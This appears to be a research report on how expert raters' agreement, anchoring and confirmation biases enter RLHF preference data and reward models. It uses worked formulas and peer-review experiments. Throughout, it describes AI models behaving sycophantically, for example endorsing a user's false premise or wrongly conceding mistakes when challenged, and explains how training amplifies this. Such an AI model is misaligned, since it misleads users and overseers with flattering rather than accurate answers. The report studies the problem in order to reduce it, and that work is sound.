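# Agreement, anchoring and confirmation biases among expert evaluators

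## Background: expert ratings in model training and the three biases

Expert evaluators are people with professional training or a relevant degree, such as physicians, lawyers and scientists, whom AI developers pay to judge answers in their subject from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers at first relied mainly on crowdworkers, paid online raters hired without regard to training in the subject. Researchers came to suspect that crowdworkers' ratings trained models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One proposed remedy is to hire experts instead. Whether that works depends on how much experts still favour conclusions they already hold or that someone has just shown them.

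Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that a new blood-pressure tablet is giving them headaches. Later in the message, the patient mentions that the headaches began two weeks before the first tablet. The model produces two answers. One agrees that the tablet is to blame and suggests asking for a different drug. The other points out that the tablet cannot have started headaches that began before the patient took it, and suggests looking for another cause. The physician who has to pick the better answer already has a view about how often such tablets cause headaches.

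### From a rater's choice to a change in the model

When the physician picks an answer, the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one as a single record. Many thousands of these records make up the preference data, which the developer uses to train a second program, the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Under the usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores represents how often raters would pick one answer over the other. Equal scores mean an even split, and a wide gap means nearly all raters would pick the higher-scoring answer.

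Then the language model goes back into training. It generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No physician needs to read the answers at this last stage. The reward model stands in for the raters on prompts they never saw, so a habit in their choices can carry over to other patients and other drugs. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a habit grows under training.)

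Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of training feedback in fields where no program can check the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), checklist criteria serve directly as the training reward. In an example from *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, and an AI grader's scores against those criteria became the reward. An expert's opinion enters the rubric once, and the grader then applies it to every answer. If the physician wrote "names the tablet as a likely cause" into the rubric, every answer that agreed would gain credit.

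### Sycophancy, and why suspicion fell on crowdworkers

Sycophancy is a model's endorsement of a user's stated or implied view when that view calls for correction or qualification. If the headaches had begun the day after the first tablet, agreeing with the patient might well be good medicine rather than sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement in their measurements.

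In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tied sycophancy to human raters. They tested five AI assistants. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers also examined a public set of crowdworkers' choices and found that crowdworkers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

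A crowdworker might choose the agreeing answer because someone without medical training may not know what the dates in the patient's message imply. They can still judge whether an answer reads well and takes the patient seriously, and the agreeing answer does both. Sharma and colleagues ended by calling for training methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". The works they cite at that point mostly propose AI help for raters, or AI raters, rather than expert raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since weakened the case against crowdworkers, finding only a weak preference for validating answers in three datasets, often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

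The argument for using experts is that they know the subject. A physician knows or can work out which answer is correct, and is more likely to notice an error in a fluent paragraph. The patient's claim that the tablet is the cause (the "stated premise" in this literature) falls within the physician's field, so the physician can reject it rather than only grade how politely each answer handled it.

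Physicians choose differently from ordinary users. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions, each with a pair of answers, and had three physicians judge each pair independently. Most pairs already had a general user's verdict, which the physicians matched only 60 to 64% of the time. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians therefore share something that users lack, but agreement rates cannot show whether it is medical knowledge or a common professional taste.

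### What developers now ask experts to do

AI companies buy expert judgment on a large scale. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. In September 2025, the developer xAI cut about 500 jobs, dismissed most of its generalist "AI tutors" and announced a plan to expand its specialist team tenfold, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

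Crowdworkers still do some of this work, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the company engages "crowd workers" through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but does not give their qualifications.

Experts' tasks vary, which affects where a bias could enter. Some experts write the prompts. HealthDay's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* reports that physicians designed both the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, and its more than 57,000 scoring criteria. On one Mercor project, contractors wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). When one person writes all three, the same mistaken belief can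 affect the question, the ideal answer and the criteria.

Other experts compare or rate answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped in one or more ways, such as writing ideal responses and rating the safety of answers from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared a new model with older ones. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with the models' answers. Using a separate panel was sensible because nobody had to rate their own work.

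The largest share of OpenAI's physician work seems to go into feedback and evaluation criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. By June, the physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses. OpenAI says that it turns this feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, and the rubrics help researchers measure the model. OpenAI also says that the feedback informs how ChatGPT responds, but none of its three posts describes using physicians' choices between two answers to train a reward model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that over 1,000 physicians helped to "curate training data" but does not specify the task.

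*ClinAlign* is more useful for tracing how an expert's choice reaches a trained model. Lyu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, took the majority vote of the three physicians on each pair. They then gave a language model the question, both answers and the vote's result, and had it draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician corrected the draft and another audited the corrections. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles with physicians' help, and a model used these principles to write criteria for 16,872 further questions.

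The order of these steps matters because the drafting model is given the winning answer before it writes any criteria. If two of three physicians had preferred the answer blaming the tablet, the draft would tend to list that answer's merits, and the reviewing physicians would be editing a justification for a choice already made. They might catch the problem, since flagging incorrect items was part of their job. But a rubric based on a preference is not an independent check on it, and whatever the reviewers miss can pass into the general principles and then affect questions that no physician compared.

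### The three biases in the physician's choice

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Suppose the physician has long thought that tablets of this kind cause more headaches than the official figures suggest. The patient's opening line fits that belief, and the physician may skim past the sentence with the dates. If they do notice it, they may judge the correcting answer more strictly, wondering whether the patient has misremembered, while accepting the agreeing answer without similar scrutiny.

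Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) review this research in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* and find confirmation bias at every stage of thinking, from what people notice to how they search for more information. People process information in line with a hypothesis even when they have no stake in the outcome. They also do so when they are trying to be unbiased, and the review cites work on scientists, forensic investigators and courts as evidence. Good intentions and professional duty are therefore weak protection. Oeberst and Imhoff also count knowledge as a kind of belief, and for their purposes it doesn't matter whether a belief is true. This complicates the case for using experts, because the training that lets a physician spot the right answer also supplies the prior beliefs on which confirmation bias works. A general review cannot establish how large the effect is when physicians judge answers.

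Anchoring means adjusting too little from a value, label or answer seen early, and it can happen without a prior opinion. A physician with no view about these tablets still reads the patient's diagnosis first and starts from "it is the tablet". They may adjust when they reach the dates, but stop too soon, at something like "the tablet is probably part of it". The agreeing answer then looks only slightly overstated. The rating screen can also supply an anchor, for example by showing the agreeing answer first or displaying another rater's verdict.

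Agreement bias is a rater's tendency to prefer an answer because it agrees with someone's belief, beyond what the answer's accuracy warrants. Confirmation bias and anchoring describe how a judgment goes wrong, whereas agreement bias describes a pattern in the resulting choices. It comes in two forms, depending on whose belief wins:

- User-agreement favours the belief of the person who wrote the prompt. The physician picks the agreeing answer because it sides with the patient. Anchoring on the patient's claim could produce this, and so could kindness, or an instruction to choose as the patient would.
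- Self-agreement favours the rater's own belief. The physician picks whichever answer matches what they already thought about the tablet. Confirmation bias is the natural route to it.

With crowdworkers, user-agreement and self-agreement are often impossible to separate. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, the voters are the users themselves, so an answer that flatters the user also flatters the rater. This report calls such a set-up author-coupled labelling. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes close to it because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, it asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. A physician who rates a stranger's conversation is not the user, so hiring experts in that role can weaken user-agreement while leaving self-agreement unchanged or even strengthening it, since experts have more opinions about their subject.

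Even then, a single choice reveals little about its cause. In the example, where the dates rule the tablet out as the origin of the headaches, the possibilities are these:

| The physician's own view | Picks the agreeing answer | Picks the correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet is the cause (same as the patient, and wrong) | User-agreement or self-agreement, with no way to separate them | Accuracy outweighed both beliefs |
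| The tablet is not the cause (right) | User-agreement, or an unrelated reason such as tone or length | Accuracy or self-agreement, with no way to separate them |

The bottom right cell is troublesome because an expert who is usually right will usually choose the accurate answer, even if they always choose the one that matches their own opinion. We can tell whether an expert is choosing for accuracy or for agreement only where the expert is wrong or the competing answers are equally good.

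Self-agreement can also do damage while making a model less sycophantic. Suppose instead that the headaches began the day after the first tablet, and that the physician thinks patients blame their drugs too readily and so picks the answer that corrects the patient. Training on many such choices would teach the model to contradict patients who may well be right, and a test that counted only excessive agreement with users would show an improvement.

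Asking several physicians does not necessarily help. A majority vote removes errors that differ from rater to rater, but, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, a bias that raters share survives the usual agreement checks. The paper is about shared working conditions, but its reasoning applies just as well to a belief that a generation of physicians learned in the same lectures. The 71 to 77% agreement that OpenAI reports among its clinicians indicates how consistent they are, but it is little evidence of whether their shared opinions are correct.

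### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

Studies in which people rate or choose between AI answers bear directly on the question, and two large datasets of this kind include experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 blinded choices between pairs of answers and over 376,000 ratings against set criteria, from at least 736 clinicians. MultiPref, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Both datasets show how experts choose, but to identify self-agreement, a researcher also needs to know what each rater believed before reading the answers. MultiPref's additional data covers ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, the strength of each preference, and the time spent, but not these prior beliefs.

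Much of the evidence on experts' beliefs comes from other tasks and bears on AI ratings only by analogy. Studies of peer review can compare scientists' verdicts on papers that support or contradict their views, and clinical studies can vary what a physician reads before making a diagnosis. Such work can establish that trained people have these biases in their own field, which is most of what advocates of expert raters deny. The size of the effect in AI rating is harder to infer because the tasks differ. A reviewer judges one manuscript at length and may have a reputation invested in its conclusion. A paid rater compares two short texts side by side and may have no stake in the topic. Experiments in which a physician sees an AI system's suggestion before diagnosing are closer to the rating task, but they are still only analogous because the physician makes a diagnosis and does not grade the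 suggestion.

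## Theory: how a rater's beliefs become a model's agreement

A physician who wrongly prefers the answer blaming the tablet adds one record to a dataset of many thousands. Whether the finished model then agrees more often with mistaken patients depends on the other raters' choices and on what training does with all of them. Shapira and colleagues work this out mathematically, first from raters' choices to the reward model's scores, then from those scores to the language model's answers. They treat the raters as one population and don't distinguish experts from others. On their account, hiring experts can only help by changing the choices that go into training, because the rest of the process is the same whoever the raters are.

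### From choices to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A leads by 1, the probability is 73%, and if A leads by 2, it is 88%.

The formula is often easier to use in reverse, with log-odds. The log-odds of something with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 27% becomes about −1. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that raters prefer A are exactly r(A) − r(B). Fitting a reward model therefore means looking for scores whose differences match the log-odds in the raters' choices.

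When a prompt contains a false premise, an answer that agrees with it and an answer that corrects it form a mixed pair. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One answer says "you're basically right" and describes how the body supposedly converts the tissue. Another says that the answer is no, and that muscle may waste away but does not become fat.

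Only mixed pairs can teach the reward model to score agreeing answers as a group above correcting ones. A rater's choice between two agreeing answers may teach it which is better written, but carries no information about whether agreeing was a good idea.

### The mixed-pair bias statistic

A language model could write many different agreeing answers to the same prompt, and many correcting ones. For each possible mixed pair, let p be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues convert each p into log-odds and average over the pairs, giving more weight to answers that the model is more likely to write:

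B(x) = average over mixed pairs of ln(p / (1 − p))

Here x is the prompt. A positive B means raters lean towards agreement on that prompt, and a negative B means they lean towards correction.

The sign of B predicts whether the reward model will favour agreeing or correcting answers on average. For each mixed pair, the log-odds equal the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score. The average of the log-odds over all the pairs is B, and the average of the score differences is what the paper calls the mean reward gap, so the two are equal and have the same sign. This assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to assign any score, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

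B is an average of log-odds, so it can give a different result from a simple count of votes. Suppose a model has ten equally likely agreeing answers to a prompt. Nine of them win 60% of votes against any correcting answer. The tenth contains dangerous advice and wins 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all votes, yet B is about −0.09, because the log-odds of 1% are −4.6 and the log-odds of 60% are only 0.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward can favour correction even when agreeing answers win nearly every comparison. Physicians who lean slightly towards agreement but almost never accept a dangerous answer could therefore produce a reward model that scores correction higher on average.

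Real choices may not fit the formula. Raters can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The paper's appendix has a four-answer case in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07, in the opposite direction. The link between B and the gap still holds when the misfit is limited. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point on mixed pairs can reduce the gap by at most 0.11. With a misfit that small, a large B is a safe guide to what the reward model will favour, but a B close to zero is not.

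### How training amplifies a small lean

Once the scores are fixed, training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. In the idealised version, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β is the optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes the model away from where it started.

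The multiplication explains why a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.3 above every correcting one. The reward model would learn this gap from raters who chose the agreeing answer 57% of the time. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, both for this gap and for the reverse case, where correcting answers score 0.3 higher. The numbers are illustrative.

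| Optimization pressure (β) | Agreeing answers score 0.3 higher | Agreeing answers score 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 24% |
| 5 | 66% | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% |

A split of 57 to 43 among the raters has become a model that agrees nine times out of ten. The same procedure also turns a slight preference for correction into a model that almost always corrects, so amplification isn't harmful in itself. (Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the harmful drift.)

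Their general theorem covers scores that vary within each group. Agreement rises exactly when the agreeing answers that the model already gives have a higher average e^(βr) than the correcting answers it already gives. Under weak pressure, this depends only on the mean reward gap, and so on the sign of B.

Under stronger pressure, the best-scoring answers in each group count for more, so the average can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. For the ten agreeing answers above, B was negative, so very gentle training would reduce agreement. But as β grows, the dangerous answer becomes so rare that it can decline little further, while the nine that raters mildly preferred keep gaining. Once β passes about 0.1, their gains outweigh its losses, and the model agrees more often than it did before training. Under strong pressure, physicians who veto dangerous agreement would get a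 model that agrees far more than before, though almost never dangerously. Shapira and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which agreement rises under weak pressure but falls under strong pressure because a few correcting answers score extremely high.

The drift also depends on the model's answers before training. If the untrained model hardly ever generates the claim that muscle turns into fat, training has very few agreeing answers to promote. The drift is largest where the model is about equally likely to agree or disagree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a similar chain from biased choices to a biased model, starting from raters' working conditions rather than a preference for agreement.

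### Measured tilts in public reward models

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues had built to measure sycophancy, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting doubt, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

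For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rates were slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar across the three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

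These reward models therefore preferred correction on most prompts. The 30 to 40% is a share of prompts and does not measure how large each tilt was. Some of the tilt may reflect style, since a model instructed to support the user probably writes more warmly, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contains a real misconception. One of the three that the paper prints as a random sample asks, "What is your favorite color?", with the user suggesting blue.

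Another test was whether the tilt predicts behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. Raising N increases the optimization pressure without more training, because an answer's weight is its rank (the fraction of answers it matches or beats) raised to the power N − 1. When N is 16, the median answer has about one 33,000th of the weight of the best.

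The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different language model from the one that wrote the 128 answers. As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on prompts with a negative one. This is good evidence that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, and nobody traced its scores back to the raters whose choices trained it.

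They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy after. But this was a single comparison, and work on other models suggests that preference training often adds little. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

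Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage at which sycophancy originates depends on the kind of pressure. They inserted sentences such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how much each model's probabilities shifted. Every base model, trained on text without human ratings, already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those that had received supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training.

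These results are consistent with the theory. If a reward model favours correction on most prompts and agreement on the rest, the effects can partly cancel, and the net effect could be to increase or decrease sycophancy. But the results do limit how much of a model's sycophancy can be attributed to raters' choices, and therefore how much of it better choices could remove. They also make the experts who write example answers more important. A physician's mistaken belief about a drug could reach the model through an ideal answer the physician wrote for fine-tuning, without anyone comparing two answers.

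### The author-coupling conjecture

A positive B shows that raters lean towards agreement, but not why. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this lean could come from user-agreement, if raters like answers that feel supportive, or from self-agreement, if they share the user's misconception.

They reason that if self-agreement contributes much to the bias, the bias should be worst under author-coupled labelling, where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who sincerely asks a question with a false premise believes the premise, so a rater who wrote the question always shares the user's error, while an independent rater shares it only sometimes. They therefore conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than independent labelling does.

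The conjecture is untested. The closest thing to a real case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to their own prompts. OpenAI believes the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not compare users' ratings with strangers' ratings of the same answers.

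Comparing existing datasets doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt, because the three that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. One of them, Community Alignment, looks more promising for a test within a single dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that the dataset's annotators chose among four answers both to prompts supplied by the researchers and to prompts they wrote themselves. A researcher could compare the same person's choices in the two conditions, though people's own prompts will tend to be about different things. Showing the same answers to a prompt's author and to a stranger with similar training would be a cleaner test.

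Even a positive result would leave some doubt about the cause. An author who reads "you're basically right" is being complimented personally, so coupling may strengthen the effect of flattery as well as the effect of the author's beliefs. The prediction also applies only to sincere prompts. A physician who writes a false premise to test a model does not believe it, and will probably judge answers that accept it unusually strictly.

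### A worked example with crowdworkers and experts

The example below is illustrative. It puts user-agreement, self-agreement and accuracy into one formula to see when experts would do better than crowdworkers. The numbers are invented, and no study has estimated them. For a prompt with a false premise, let a rater's log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer be

d + s·z − k

where

- d is the pull towards the user's view, set at 0.5;
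- s is the pull of the rater's own belief, set at 1;
- z is +1 if the rater shares the user's error and −1 if not;
- k is the weight that the rater gives to accuracy, set at 0.4 for crowdworkers and 0.8 for experts.

Suppose half the crowdworkers share the error. Their log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are 0.5 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.1, so they choose it 75% of the time. The other half's log-odds are 0.5 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.9, so they choose it 29% of the time. Overall, the crowdworkers choose the agreeing answer 52% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.08.

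The raters' probabilities have to be averaged before the log-odds are taken, because a reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is rating, and so fits the share of raters who prefer each answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to such shares rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's share of the vote against every other option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes reward learning as an implicit vote among raters who disagree. With only two answers, the Borda ranking is the majority's choice, and the score gap is the log-odds of the vote share.

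| Raters | Share who hold the user's error | Votes for the agreeing answer | Resulting log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 50% | 52% | 0.08 |
| Experts | 10% | 26% | −1.05 |
| Experts | 80% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Experts | 100% | 67% | 0.70 |

When only one expert in ten shares the error, hiring experts works very well, because the reward model learns a clear preference for correction. When four in five share it, the experts are worse than the crowdworkers, even though they care twice as much about accuracy. With these numbers, the experts on average prefer agreement to correction once more than about 63% of them hold the mistaken belief.

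In the last row, the author-coupled case, every expert rates answers to a question they asked while sincerely mistaken. The result, 0.70, favours agreement far more than the 0.08 from crowdworkers who rate strangers' prompts. Crowdworkers in the same position as the experts would reach 1.1, so experts still favour agreement less when both groups rate their own prompts. A developer who switched from independent crowdworkers to author-coupled experts could lose more from the change of set-up than they gained from the expertise.

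Without self-agreement (s = 0), the experts' log-odds would be −0.3 however many of them were mistaken. With it, the log-odds fall to −1.05 where experts are mostly right and rise to 0.31 where they are mostly wrong. Experts' attachment to their own opinions therefore helps make them good raters on questions that their profession has got right.

The formula probably underestimates how often mistaken experts prefer the agreeing answer. It assumes that every rater who values accuracy will favour the correcting answer for that reason, but a physician who believes the false claim will think the agreeing answer is the accurate one. Valuing accuracy can lead such a physician to the correcting answer only if that answer is persuasive or the physician looks the matter up. If k is 0 for raters who share the error, the log-odds rise from 0.31 to 0.83 when 80% share it, and from 0.70 to 1.5 when all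 do. When 10% do, the log-odds hardly change, at −0.97.

### Self-agreement teaches the raters' view to every user

So far each user has held the mistaken belief. The two forms of agreement bias have different effects when users' beliefs differ. Suppose that a certain tablet rarely causes headaches but all the physicians in a rating pool believe it often does. Suppose also that there is no pull towards the user (d = 0), while s stays at 1 and k at 0.8.

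If a patient shares the physicians' mistaken belief that the tablets are to blame, the agreeing answer is wrong, and its log-odds are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If a patient correctly doubts that the tablets are to blame, the agreeing answer is accurate but contradicts the physicians, and its log-odds are −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The wrong answer is favored by 0.2 in log-odds in both cases, as it would be for a patient who had no opinion.

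Training on these choices would teach the model to repeat the physicians' view to everyone. It would reward agreement with users only when they shared the raters' belief. The first patient would get what looks like sycophancy, and the second would get an unjustified correction. If the physicians had been right, the same bias would have looked like expertise, because the accurate answer would have led by 1.8 for every patient.

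User-agreement shows up differently in ratings because the favoured answer changes with the user's position. Shapira and colleagues point out that B can be positive for prompts that take opposite sides of the same question. A simple check is therefore to ask the question from both sides. Raters who favour the agreeing answer both times are siding with the user, whereas raters who favour the same conclusion both times are choosing either what is true or what they already believed.

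A researcher could distinguish those two by using a question on which neither answer is more accurate, but the average can still hide the bias. Suppose half the physicians in the rater pool hold one view on such a question and half hold the other. With s at 1, each physician picks the answer matching their own view 73% of the time. The opposing biases cancel, so each answer gets 50% of the votes and B is zero, even though every rater is biased. To detect the bias, a researcher would have to compare the raters who hold one view with those who hold the other.

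## Experiments on journal and conference reviewers

Peer review lets researchers compare experts' judgments. A journal or conference sends a manuscript to specialists, called reviewers or referees, who grade it and recommend whether to publish it. An experimenter can send the same manuscript to different groups of reviewers, changing only the results or the author's name between groups. If the groups are large enough and their grades differ, the quality of the work cannot explain the difference.

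### Behaviourists reviewing evidence on rewards

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran the first controlled experiment of this kind. He chose 75 referees from the guest-reviewer list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology, and asked each to review a short article for a forthcoming volume. The article was fictitious but addressed a real dispute. Critics of behaviourism argued that rewarding children for an activity can undermine their own interest in it, and behaviourists almost uniformly denied this. In the article, preschool children won toy prizes for solving puzzles, and weeks after the prizes stopped, the experimenters checked whether the children still played with the puzzles.

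Every referee read the same introduction and methods. One group of 15 then read results that supported the behaviourist view. For a second group, Mahoney swapped the labels and data on two of the curves in the graph, so that the same pattern counted against that view. A third group saw no results. The last two groups read ambiguous results, followed by a discussion section that argued for the behaviourist view in one group and against it in the other.

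Sixty-seven referees returned reviews. Mahoney converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. A recommendation of 0 meant rejection, and 6 meant acceptance without changes.

| What the referee read | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the behaviourist view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
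| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, discussion for it | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, discussion against it | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Referees rated identical methods 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not. One referee who read the supportive results, without the discussion section, wrote, "I don't see how it could be very far off the mark." Another, given the unsupportive results, found "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin.

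The error in the last column was an accident. Mahoney had overlooked a mistake in the methods section, which described an impossible division of eight children into groups of three. The tables in the versions with results showed data for 12 children. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read welcome results mentioned the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. The referees who saw no results lacked the clue in the tables, and 5 of 14 noticed the error. This suggests that the difference arose more because unwelcome results made referees search harder than because welcome results made them less careful. But the two mixed-results groups don't fit this pattern neatly. Both gave the paper poor marks, yet one noticed the error nearly twice as often as the other.

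These are large differences between small groups. The gap of 1.8 points on methods has a test statistic of 2.06, which implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 3.5 points. (The intervals that Mahoney printed are centred on the test statistics instead of the differences, apparently by mistake.) A test across all five groups found no significant difference in methods ratings. The evidence for bias comes more from the agreement between several measures than from any one of them.

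The slant of the discussion section had no detectable effect. When the data were ambiguous, manuscripts with a behaviourist conclusion received slightly lower recommendations on average than those with the opposite conclusion. This counts against the simplest form of agreement bias, in which experts reward any text whose conclusion they share. These referees seem to have responded to what the data showed. The result may not carry over to AI answers, which often consist mostly of conclusions and give little data to check them against.

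Mahoney inferred the referees' views from their association with the journal rather than asking them. Some may have doubted the behaviourist position, in which case the true effect of belief is probably larger than the one he measured. More seriously, he recruited no referees who opposed that position, so he can't rule out that any psychologist of the time would have found the unwelcome result less plausible. He can rule out a general preference for clear findings, because the welcome and unwelcome versions reported equally clear patterns.

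The referees also rated several qualities separately. Among those who read clear results, ratings of the methods and final recommendations had a correlation of 0.94, so the referees hardly judged the two independently. Agreement between referees was very poor. On methods it was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, although the referees had predicted about 0.69. A group of experts can therefore share a bias even when they disagree about almost everything else.

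### Opposed camps and the strength of belief

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 study of scientists' prior beliefs surveyed both parapsychologists, who study claims of telepathy and similar powers, and members of sceptical organisations. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, he mailed 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. Each respondent judged a report of a hypothetical but representative telepathy experiment in which a "sender" tried to transmit an image to a "receiver". The experiment was either well or badly designed, with differences in matters such as how the experimenters chose images at random and kept the two people apart, and its results were either positive or negative.

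Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments whose results matched their beliefs. Differences between the reports themselves probably don't explain this, since results that lowered a report's ratings in one camp raised them in the other. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p between 0.05 and 0.10). People who cared most about the dispute may also have been the most likely to reply, which would make both camps look more partisan than they are.

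Koehler also asked for written comments, most of which were negative. The well-designed experiments did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones. A developer who turned such comments into scoring criteria would learn little about which experiment was better.

In his other experiment, described in MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. They rated studies that fitted their belief more favourably, and the effect was greater when the belief was strong. Because the issues were fictitious, no participant could have had a career or reputation at stake in them, which supports Oeberst and Imhoff's conclusion that the bias needs no personal stake.

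Paid raters may still avoid confirmation bias in many cases because their beliefs are weak. In the research that MacCoun reviews, people with extreme attitudes reliably favoured evidence that supported their views, but researchers had difficulty reproducing the effect in people with moderate attitudes. A physician working through a batch of unrelated questions will have only a mild opinion on most of them. If the same rule holds for AI answers, self-agreement would occur mainly on the questions a physician feels strongly about, and an average over the whole batch would understate its level on those questions.

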